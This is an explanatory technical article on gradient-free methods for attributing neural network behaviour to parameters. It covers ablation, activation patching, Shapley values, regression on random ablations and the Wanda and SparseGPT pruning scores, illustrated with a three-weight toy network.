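# Gradient-free attribution of behaviour to neural network parameters, compared with gradient-based methods

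## What it means for parameters to be linked to a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training changes these values until the network does its task well, but does not show which weights do what. Parameter attribution is the attempt to find the weights in a trained network that produce a given behaviour, such as solving school arithmetic problems. Many methods start from gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the output and which take a lot of memory to compute. Some gradient-free methods delete parts of the network and measure the damage, others multiply weights by the signals that reach them, and others compare the network's errors before and after a small change to the weights. The value of the resulting ranking of weights depends on what its author means by a link between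 a weight and a behaviour, and researchers mean at least four different things.

### The forward pass, the loss and the gradient

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and transforms the vectors layer by layer. It then outputs a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The values the model computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

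The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If raising a weight by 0.001 moves the loss from 2.000 to 2.003, the entry for that weight is about 3.

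Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the whole list at once. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. At each layer, it computes the sensitivity of the loss to that layer's activations by multiplying the sensitivity to the next layer's activations by the local slopes between the two. Those slopes depend on the activations from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them. This is why fine-tuning a large language model (continuing its training on new data) typically takes two to three times the memory of running it, according to *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026).

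### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation of a transformer as a running sum. For each token the model holds a vector of length $d$, the residual stream. Every layer adds two terms to it, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

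Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term is added. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers, so it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each module. For a fixed input, layer normalisation is close to multiplying by a single factor. Removing part of the network changes that factor, which slightly changes all the other contributions.

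An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and information moves between tokens only in these heads. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much a token draws on each of the tokens before it. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what information moves between tokens and what the head adds to the residual stream.

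The MLP works on each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A simple choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of the vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron. Neuron $j$ consists of row $j$ of $W_1$ (its incoming weights), entry $j$ of $b_1$, and column $j$ of $W_2$ (its outgoing weights). Works that write activations as row vectors, such as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), swap the rows and columns. Many recent models have a gated MLP with a third matrix, which gives every neuron a second set of incoming weights.

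### The behaviour metric and the removal effect

Attribution needs a number that represents the behaviour, called the behaviour metric $m$. It might be the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, the loss on a set of arithmetic texts, or the share of problems solved. The choice matters because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, while a logit difference also reflects shifts too small to change the answer.

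Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network and $S$ for some set of weights or components. The removal effect of $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = m(\theta) - m(\theta \text{ with } S \text{ removed})$$

and it is positive when removal lowers the metric. (If $m$ is a loss, damage shows up as a negative number.) The plainest way to remove something is to set it to zero. Barez and colleagues define an intervention effect of the same form, except that they replace activations and leave the weights alone. In some cases the two come to the same thing: zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights is equivalent to zeroing its activation on every token. In others they differ. A weight set to zero is zero on all inputs, whereas a researcher can alter an activation at a single token, as happens in activation patching, where the replacement comes from a run on another input. And zeroing one incoming weight only shifts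 the sum that enters the neuron, which matches no removal of a whole component.

Measuring $\Delta$ for every weight in a large model is impractical. Zhang and colleagues point out that the compute needed for interventions grows linearly with the number of objects, since each one needs its own forward pass. At ten passes a second, removing each weight of an eight-billion-weight model one at a time would take about 25 years for a single example. Even that would not cover combinations of weights, and removal effects are not additive, so removing two weights together can have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Most attribution scores are attempts to estimate $\Delta$ with less compute or to replace it with another quantity.

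### Weights, neurons, heads and directions

The set $S$ can consist of single weights or larger units, and the units vary widely in size. The counts below assume a model with $d = 4{,}096$, a head dimension of 128 and an ungated MLP.

| Unit | Weights that belong to it | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One entry of one matrix | 1 |
| MLP neuron | Row $j$ of $W_1$, entry $j$ of $b_1$, column $j$ of $W_2$ | 8,193 |
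| Attention head | Its $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ | 2,097,152 |
| Direction in the residual stream | A rank-one part of every matrix that adds to the stream | No separate set |

Some papers use "neuron" for a single weight, although a neuron has thousands of weights. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so those weights do not belong to any one head.

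A direction is a weighted combination of activations, such as 0.6 times one entry of the residual stream plus 0.8 times another. Replacing a matrix $W$ with $W - vv^\top W$ stops it from adding anything along a direction $v$ of length 1. The subtracted part has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row, but it can change nearly every entry of $W$ a little. A method that ranks weights one by one can report such a change only by listing most of the matrix.

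Researchers have not agreed on the right unit of analysis. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes many cases where a network's human-interpretable features lie along directions that no group of neurons spans. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that studying individual neurons will not be illuminating if the information sits in such directions. A poor choice of unit, made before any analysis begins, can therefore make the analysis fail. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablates whole layers instead, because nobody could say how to group neurons, but concedes that layers are probably too coarse.

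Removing individual weights can be more selective than removing a whole neuron. If a polysemantic neuron serves arithmetic through some of its incoming weights and spelling through others, removing only the arithmetic weights can stop the first use and preserve the second. This only works if the two uses come in through different weights, and there are several thousand times as many weights as neurons to consider.

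### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In the weakest sense, weights are "linked to" a behaviour such as arithmetic if they are active while the model does it. A weight has the same value on every input, so "active" here means that the activation it multiplies is large. Large activations take little compute to find, but Zhang and colleagues warn that they do not establish causal necessity, since a later layer may cancel what a highly active part of the network contributes.

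A researcher may instead mean that the part predicts the behaviour. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this by erasing the property from the activations and testing whether the model gets worse at its task.

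Removing a part tests the next claim, that the behaviour needs the part. Barez and colleagues score this necessity as the fraction of the metric lost when the part is removed, which is the removal effect divided by $m(\theta)$. Sufficiency is the separate claim that the part alone is enough for the behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests both claims for groups of MLP neurons. It tests necessity by setting the group to zero, with six randomly chosen neurons as the baseline. For sufficiency, it keeps the group and zeroes every other MLP neuron in the chosen layers, except a few that are always on. A third run zeroes the group as well. If the prediction survives this run, the layers did not matter for that prompt, and any group would have passed the sufficiency test.

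The strongest claim is that only the behaviour in question needs the part. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can differ from the weaker claim that the behaviour needs the part. In five language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers set to zero the weights that scored highest on mathematics problems. The models lost their mathematical ability, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. When the researchers spared the weights that also scored highly on non-mathematical text, mathematics still collapsed, but the other abilities dropped about as much as after random pruning. The comparison covers only those two other abilities, so the remaining weights may still be needed for behaviours that were not tested.

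"Specific" is used in two senses, and the second can mislead. For Barez and colleagues, specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a part lowers the score on arithmetic, the target, by 0.4 and the score on reading, the only control, by 0.1, specificity is 0.8. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) instead treats features as specific when interventions on matched random features do not have the same effect. This test shows that the features matter more to the target behaviour than the random ones do, but not whether they also matter to other behaviours.

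Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the kind of evidence behind them. Evidence from activity or prediction is associational, and no amount of it establishes what an intervention would do. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verb ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure shows how often claims are loosely worded, not how often results are false.

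Joshi and colleagues go further and treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which averages over many prompts cannot establish. Such a claim seems easier to test in a network than in most systems. As *The Hydra Effect* points out, researchers know the network's causal model down to the individual parameter and can rerun it at will, so they can run the same prompt with $S$ set to zero and compare the results. The comparison does not show whether zero was a fair replacement, or what happens on untested prompts.

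### Gradient-free is not the same as forward-only

A method is gradient-free if it uses no gradient computed by backpropagation. "Forward-only" is a narrower term for scores computed from the weights and from activations recorded in ordinary forward passes, with no intervention on the network. Activation patching is gradient-free but not forward-only, because it intervenes on the network's activations.

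Finite differences are another case. Nudge a weight $w$ up and down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, run the network both times, and compute

$$\frac{L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}$$

This takes two forward passes and no backpropagation, so it saves memory while approximating the number that backpropagation would compute. Like a gradient, it estimates the effect of a tiny change, but removing parameters is often a larger change. The training method in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* is close to the border between gradient-free and gradient-based methods. It projects the prediction error at the output directly onto the late layers and skips the backward pass through the body of the model. In the last quarter of the layers of six models, this substitute for the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.59 with the true gradient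 of the MLP weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

### The three-weight example

A network with three weights is enough to separate most of these ideas. It has inputs $x = (1, 5, 1)$ and weights $a = 2$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 3$, which give three hidden values:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a x_1) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b x_2) = 2, \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c x_3) = 3$$

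The behaviour metric is

$$m = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1.5) + 0 \cdot h_3 = 1.5$$

When $a$ is the only nonzero weight, $m$ is $\min(2, 1.5) = 1.5$, the full value. It is also 1.5 when only $b$ is nonzero, and 0 when both are zero, so $a$ and $b$ each suffice for the behaviour. Although $c$ is the largest weight and $h_3$ the largest activation, $c$ is irrelevant at any value because the network multiplies $h_3$ by zero.

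ReLU networks can easily produce the cap at 1.5, since $\min(s, 1.5) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - s)$. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a gate of the same form, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, as an example of an OR gate, which is on when either input is on. The paper reports tests of three discovery methods on a toy transformer containing such a gate, and none found both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest set that preserves the behaviour contains only one input of each OR gate, so searching for that set would not find both inputs either.

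Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two rocks hit a bottle together and either would have shattered it, the shattering doesn't depend on either one individually. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is rare in everyday life and very common in neural networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) likewise reports that the groups of neurons sufficient for a behaviour need not be unique. The correct answer for the three-weight example is then "either $a$ or $b$", and a list that names only one of them is wrong even though that one suffices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a network with two redundant pathways, and adds that setting single nodes by hand can distinguish the candidate explanations in that network. Finding interventions that do this in larger networks, where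 a pathway may be redundant in one context but not in another, is still an open problem.

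## Measuring contribution by removal and activation patching

Researchers were estimating removal effects long before large language models existed. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit $i$, meaning an input or a hidden neuron, as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

where $E$ is the network's error on its training set. This is the removal effect with the sign reversed. With $n$ units and $p$ training patterns it takes about $np$ runs, so they looked for something faster. They imagined a dial $\alpha_i$ on each unit's output, set to 1 in normal use and 0 when the unit is gone. Backpropagation gives the slope of the error at $\alpha_i = 1$, and the negative of that slope is an estimate of $\rho_i$. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way down to zero.

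In one toy test, the correct output depended only on input A, but inputs B and C were correlated with it. Training still gave B and C sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for A). Removal gave A a relevance of 5.36 and B and C almost none. The slope also identified A as the relevant input, but its value of 0.46 was less than a tenth of the true value.

A second test showed that the slope can even rank neurons in the wrong order of importance. One hidden neuron handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the single exception. With squared error, the exception neuron scored slightly higher (0.033 against 0.029), because the slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target. With absolute error, the rule neuron scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17.

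### Removing a part and choosing its replacement

The basic ablation procedure has not changed much since. A researcher records the intact network's behaviour metric on a calibration set, overwrites one part of the network, reruns the same examples with everything else fixed, and calculates the difference in the metric. The researcher then restores that part and overwrites the next, without retraining in between.

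Removing any sizeable part of a network tends to hurt its performance, so the effect of removing a particular part needs to be compared with a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use a random set of components with the same size and mix of types as the control. They used two gradient-based methods to locate groups of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the located group did more damage than removing the random set. But removing the group located for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own group. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method and 5.4 with the other. Doing more damage than a random set is therefore weak evidence that a group is specific to its task.

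Removal also needs a replacement value, because the next layer takes a number from every neuron as input. The common choices are zero, the neuron's mean activation over a dataset, and a resampled value, which is its activation on another randomly chosen input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on every input. Setting it to zero shifts everything downstream and may greatly reduce the model's performance, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the model relies on the neuron's constant contribution but the neuron carries no information about the input.

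The two ablations also correspond to different changes in the parameters. Zeroing the neuron is equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights, while setting it to its mean is equivalent to deleting those weights and adding 10 times their values to the bias $b_2$. A researcher who reports a mean-ablation result as the effect of "removing the neuron's weights" has therefore left part of the weights' contribution in place.

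*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself causes, for instance by giving later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage that another input-independent replacement does beyond this minimum must be spoofing.

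They measured this on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and leave the model to supply the one who receives something. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of damage from this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
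|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. Finding the best constant requires gradient descent, so the mean is the best gradient-free option here that does not require matched prompts. These results come from one task on one small model, but *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that its submodels had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation. The choice of replacement value may affect comparisons less than it affects the measured sizes of effects. Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means.

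### Activation patching

Activation patching takes its replacement from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Take the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and let the metric be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Paris prompt, and the researcher records the metric.
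2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Rome prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Paris prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the Rome prompt. The later layers then compute as usual.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching an activation $n$ as

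$$I(n) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

and average it over many pairs of prompts. This direction is called noising. Denoising goes the other way: it starts from the corrupted prompt, restores one clean activation and measures how much of the behaviour comes back.

Denoising can detect redundant values that noising misses. In the three-weight example, a corrupted input of $(0, 0, 0)$ makes every hidden value and the metric zero. Noising either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the metric at 1.5, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Denoising either one alone raises the metric from 0 to 1.5. Noising or denoising $h_3$ has no effect.

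If the behaviour needs both values, the pattern reverses. With the metric $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3)$, the clean value is 1. Noising either $h_1$ or $h_2$ reduces it to 0, but restoring only one of them in the corrupted run leaves it at 0. Patching in both directions doubles the number of patched runs but can distinguish these two cases.

Patching also assigns an effect of exactly zero to any activation that is the same on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. In the example above, some neurons may respond to the words "is the capital of" in the same way on both prompts. Patching would miss them, although zeroing them might ruin the answer. What patching can find therefore depends on what the researcher changes between prompts. Li and Janson add that building good pairs takes human judgement and may be impossible for some behaviours, especially general ones. The prompts usually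 have to match token for token except in a few positions, which is fairly easy for capital cities. It is much harder for a broad ability such as solving word problems, where changing a number leaves most of the reasoning the same.

Activation patching also requires many forward passes, and the number grows with every added pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, since each neuron has a separate activation at each token. They therefore first rank activations by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, and then patch only the top candidates.

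The best-known early case is causal tracing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, which also introduced the model-editing method ROME. They first recorded the model's activations on a factual prompt. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) of the subject's tokens, which made the correct answer much less likely. During this corrupted run, they restored internal states from the clean run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered, so causal tracing is a form of denoising. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, had an especially large effect.

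Adding noise requires no second prompt, but a noised embedding may not resemble any real word, so in the corrupted run the model may process input it was never trained to handle. Li and Janson also class added noise as only a partial ablation, because the noised value still depends on the original input.

### Why a patched activation does not identify the weights

Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of an MLP layer in the region they had identified by tracing. Tracing activations does not by itself establish which weights to edit, so whether it predicts good places to edit has to be tested empirically. The weights are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so every difference between the two runs starts in the input. Patching shows where that difference passes through and whether it affects the output, but not which weights turned it into an answer.

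In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, the activation of a single neuron depends directly on 4,096 incoming weights and a bias, and indirectly on every earlier weight that helped to produce the residual stream. The effect of patching that activation also depends on the neuron's outgoing weights and on the later layers that use its output. A large patching effect is compatible with almost any division of credit among these weights.

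Attention heads are harder still. Using the equations that Zhang and colleagues give, the output of a head at token $i$ is

$$\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. The output can change because the attention pattern $A$ changed, which involves $W_Q$ and $W_K$. It can also change because an earlier layer put something different into $x_j$, in which case the head only passed it along. Patching the attention pattern and the value vectors separately distinguishes these two cases, but both quantities still depend on the earlier layers. To test a weight, a researcher has to change the weight.

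### Redundancy under single removal

Changing the weights one at a time has its own problem, because it can miss their joint effects. In the three-weight example, each weight has a removal effect of 0, but removing $a$ and $b$ together has the full effect of 1.5. A ranking by single removal would put $c$, which does nothing, level with the two weights that produce the whole behaviour.

Mozer and Smolensky saw signs of this in small networks, where removing a hidden neuron often left performance above the training criterion, even without further training. In language models, the backup may also appear only after the removal. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer caused a later one to change its output, which partly compensated for the loss. A small removal effect can therefore mean that a part is irrelevant, that another part already does the same work, or that a later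 part compensates for its loss.

Testing every pair would catch the simplest cases but soon becomes impractical. An image classifier with 17,216 convolutional filters (the image-network counterpart of neurons) has about 148 million pairs of filters. Testing pairs would also miss a behaviour with three interchangeable parts, because the behaviour would survive the removal of any two. Detecting it would require testing triples, and the same classifier has about 850 billion of them.

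### Shapley values

One way to deal with groups is to average a part's effect over many different states of the rest of the network. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this. Let $V(S)$ be the metric when only the parts in $S$ remain. Among $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Equivalently, we can compute it by removing the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the metric falls when $i$ is removed. Three weights can be removed in six orders. Removing $a$ lowers the metric by 1.5 in the three orders where $b$ has already been removed and has no effect in the other three, so $\phi_a = 0.75$. By the same reasoning, $\phi_b = 0.75$ and $\phi_c = 0$. The values add up to 1.5, the total fall from removing all three weights.

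Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to image classifiers. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the metric that satisfies three conditions: a part that never changes the metric gets zero, two interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part's score for the sum of two metrics is the sum of its scores for each. Computing the values exactly would require evaluating all $2^n$ subsets, so they estimated them by sampling. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images.

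Two shortcuts make the sampling feasible. The first is to stop following a removal order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and to count the contribution of all later removals in that order as zero. In Inception-v3, the classifier with 17,216 filters, removing about 10% at random breaks the model, so this avoids about 90% of the runs.

The second shortcut treats the search for the top filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain options to sample next. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each filter's value. To find the top 100 filters, it keeps sampling only the filters whose bounds fall on either side of the 100th-largest estimate. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

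Removing the top 10 filters it found lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. To find filters for a particular class of image, Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy, which serves the same purpose as a contrast set. Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" then lowered accuracy on that class to 20%, while removing the top 10 chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, left it at 64%. Removing class-specific filters did not reduce overall accuracy.

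The number of runs is very large even with both shortcuts. The Inception-v3 computation used 3,000 removal orders, most of which stopped before removing 1,500 filters. That is up to 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images, although the paper reports about $4.5 \times 10^7$ forward passes. Conductance needed about $4.6 \times 10^7$ forward-and-backward passes, and the two methods took similar times on the same cluster, so avoiding gradients did not save much time here.

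The even split between $a$ and $b$ is also harder to get in a network of realistic size. Suppose a filter has exactly one backup and the network stops working once a tenth of its filters have been removed. The filter gets credit only when its backup is removed before it and both are among that first tenth, which happens in about 0.5% of removal orders. An equally important filter with no backup gets credit in 10% of orders, twenty times as many. Shapley values therefore still favour parts without a backup, though less than single removal does, which gives the redundant filter no credit.

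*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same bandit sampling scheme to find the top neurons for each task when a network learns several tasks in sequence. Here too, the scheme leaves the values of most neurons imprecise in order to rank the top ones reliably.

### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat the problem as one of prediction. Their method, COAR, removes a random few per cent of the components, runs an example, records the metric and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits one score $w_i$ per component by linear regression, so that

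$$m(\text{network with some components removed}) \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i$$

Each removal sets the component's weights to zero, so COAR scores parameters directly instead of inferring their contributions from activations. The metric is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. To test the scores, the researchers draw new random sets of components, use the formula to predict the metric after each set is removed, and correlate these predictions with the measured values.

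| Model and data | Components | Random ablations per example | Correlation (share removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.74 (10%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 (5%) |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 0.85 (2.5%) |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 0.66 (2.5%) |

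Each ablation takes one forward pass per example. For the 1,000 stories scored with GPT-2, that comes to 200 million passes.

On ResNet-50, the scores from single removals reached a correlation of only 0.34, and the gradient-based scores did worse. This is probably the clearest measurement of how poorly single removals predict joint ones. COAR's larger number of runs does not fully explain the difference, because Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beats the baselines with two to five times fewer ablations. With five times fewer, it would use 20,000 runs instead of 100,000, slightly fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove every filter once.

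A good correlation on random sets does not guarantee that the top-scoring components are the right ones, since random sets rarely contain many of them. The editing experiments are a better test. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", the researchers compared each filter's scores on fence images with its scores on reference images and removed the eight filters with the largest difference. Accuracy on fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed the same. They trained another network to label any image with a small blue square as an aeroplane, then used ten pairs of images with and without the square to find 25 filters to remove. Removing them raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and lowered accuracy on normal images by at most one percentage point. These edits, like the comparison with single removals, were done on image models, so they don't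 show how selective COAR would be in a language model.

The credit COAR gives to backups depends on how much it removes at a time. If it removes each weight in the three-weight example independently with probability $q$, the best linear fit gives $a$ and $b$ a score of $1.5q$ each, because removing $a$ matters only when $b$ is also gone. At $q = 0.5$ the score is 0.75, the same as the Shapley value. At $q = 0.05$, a typical setting for COAR, it is 0.075. Removing more at a time would give backups more credit, but a large network with half its weights missing no longer has any behaviour worth explaining. Shah and colleagues find that the scores predict best when the test removes about the same share as the ablations used to fit them, as one would expect if the scores are specific to the share removed.

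COAR's definition of a component allows single weights, but treating each weight as a component would require too many runs. The regression would have one unknown per weight, or eight billion unknowns for an eight-billion-weight model. Even for Phi-2, a much smaller model, the researchers had to group ten weight vectors into each component.

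## Scoring weights from their size and their inputs

A researcher can calculate how much removing each weight would change the output of its own layer, ignoring the rest of the model. One forward pass over the calibration set is enough to do this for every weight, without having to remove weights and rerun the model.

### The Wanda score

In a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, output $i$ on token $t$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^{(t)}$, plus a bias that makes no difference here. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero takes one term out of the sum. Output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}\,x_j^{(t)}$, and the layer's other outputs stay the same. Taken over all tokens, the size of the change is

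$$\sqrt{\sum_t \big(W_{ij}\,x_j^{(t)}\big)^2} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes across the tokens and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The right-hand side is the Wanda score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed it as a way to decide which weights a model can do without. For the layer's own output it is exact. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs only 4,096 norms to score all of its 16.8 million weights.

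The score leaves out everything after the layer. Suppose the inputs to a neuron sum to −20, and one incoming weight contributes 3 to that sum. Removing the weight lowers the sum to −23, but a ReLU turns both values into zero, so the removal has no effect even though the weight's score is 3. Even when removing a weight does change the neuron's activation, the model's output may barely change, because the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero or a later layer cancels the difference.

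The behaviour metric $m$ does not appear in the formula either, so the behaviour affects the scores only through the choice of calibration texts. Two researchers using the same set of arithmetic problems would get identical rankings, even if one were looking for the weights responsible for correct answers and the other for the weights responsible for keeping the answers in English.

The score also discards some information about the layer. Taking the absolute value removes whether a weight pushes its output up or down. The norm is the same for an input that is 1 on each of 100 tokens and an input that is 10 on one token and 0 on the rest. Because the comparison is with zero, as in zero ablation, weights on an input that never varies can score high.

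In the three-weight example, the Wanda scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $2 \times 1 = 2$, $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$, so the irrelevant weight $c$ ranks highest.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) offers one remedy. It scores whole neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the norm of its outgoing weights, which gives the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the example, the network multiplies $h_3$ by zero, so the third neuron now scores 0 and the other two score 2. This works because the zero comes directly after the neuron. If it came one layer later, the third neuron would rank first again.

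### Magnitude and SparseGPT

Pruning means setting weights to zero to make a model smaller, and the traditional rule is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. This rule works without data, but it is misleading when inputs differ in scale. In the three-weight example, $b$ is a fifth the size of $a$ but contributes the same amount.

This problem is extreme in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the hidden state are around 100 times larger than the rest. A tiny weight that multiplies one of those entries can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that magnitude pruning could remove only 10% of the weights of the language model OPT-175B before accuracy fell, and that accuracy collapsed when more than 30% were removed.

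Their own method, SparseGPT, also works on one layer at a time, but it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each removal. The error left after the best possible adjustment is

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

where entry $(j,k)$ of $H$ is the sum over tokens of input $j$ times input $k$. This uses second derivatives of the layer's error, but since that error is a quadratic function of the weights, the formula is exact and needs no backpropagation through the model.

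Wanda and SparseGPT differ, for example, when two inputs are always equal and each has a weight of 1. Removing either weight halves the output, so Wanda gives both a substantial score. SparseGPT gives both a score near zero because doubling the remaining weight would restore the output. If the off-diagonal entries of $H$ are all zero, adjusting the other weights cannot compensate for a removal, and Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score is then the square of Wanda's.

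The adjustment is unsuitable for attribution because it measures how well the layer could work without a weight after being adjusted, whereas attribution concerns what the weight does in the network as trained. SparseGPT also requires more computation than Wanda, growing with the cube of the layer's width rather than the square.

Sun and colleagues compared the three rules by removing half the weights in every linear layer without retraining, using 128 text sequences for calibration. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tasks.

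| Pruning rule | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |

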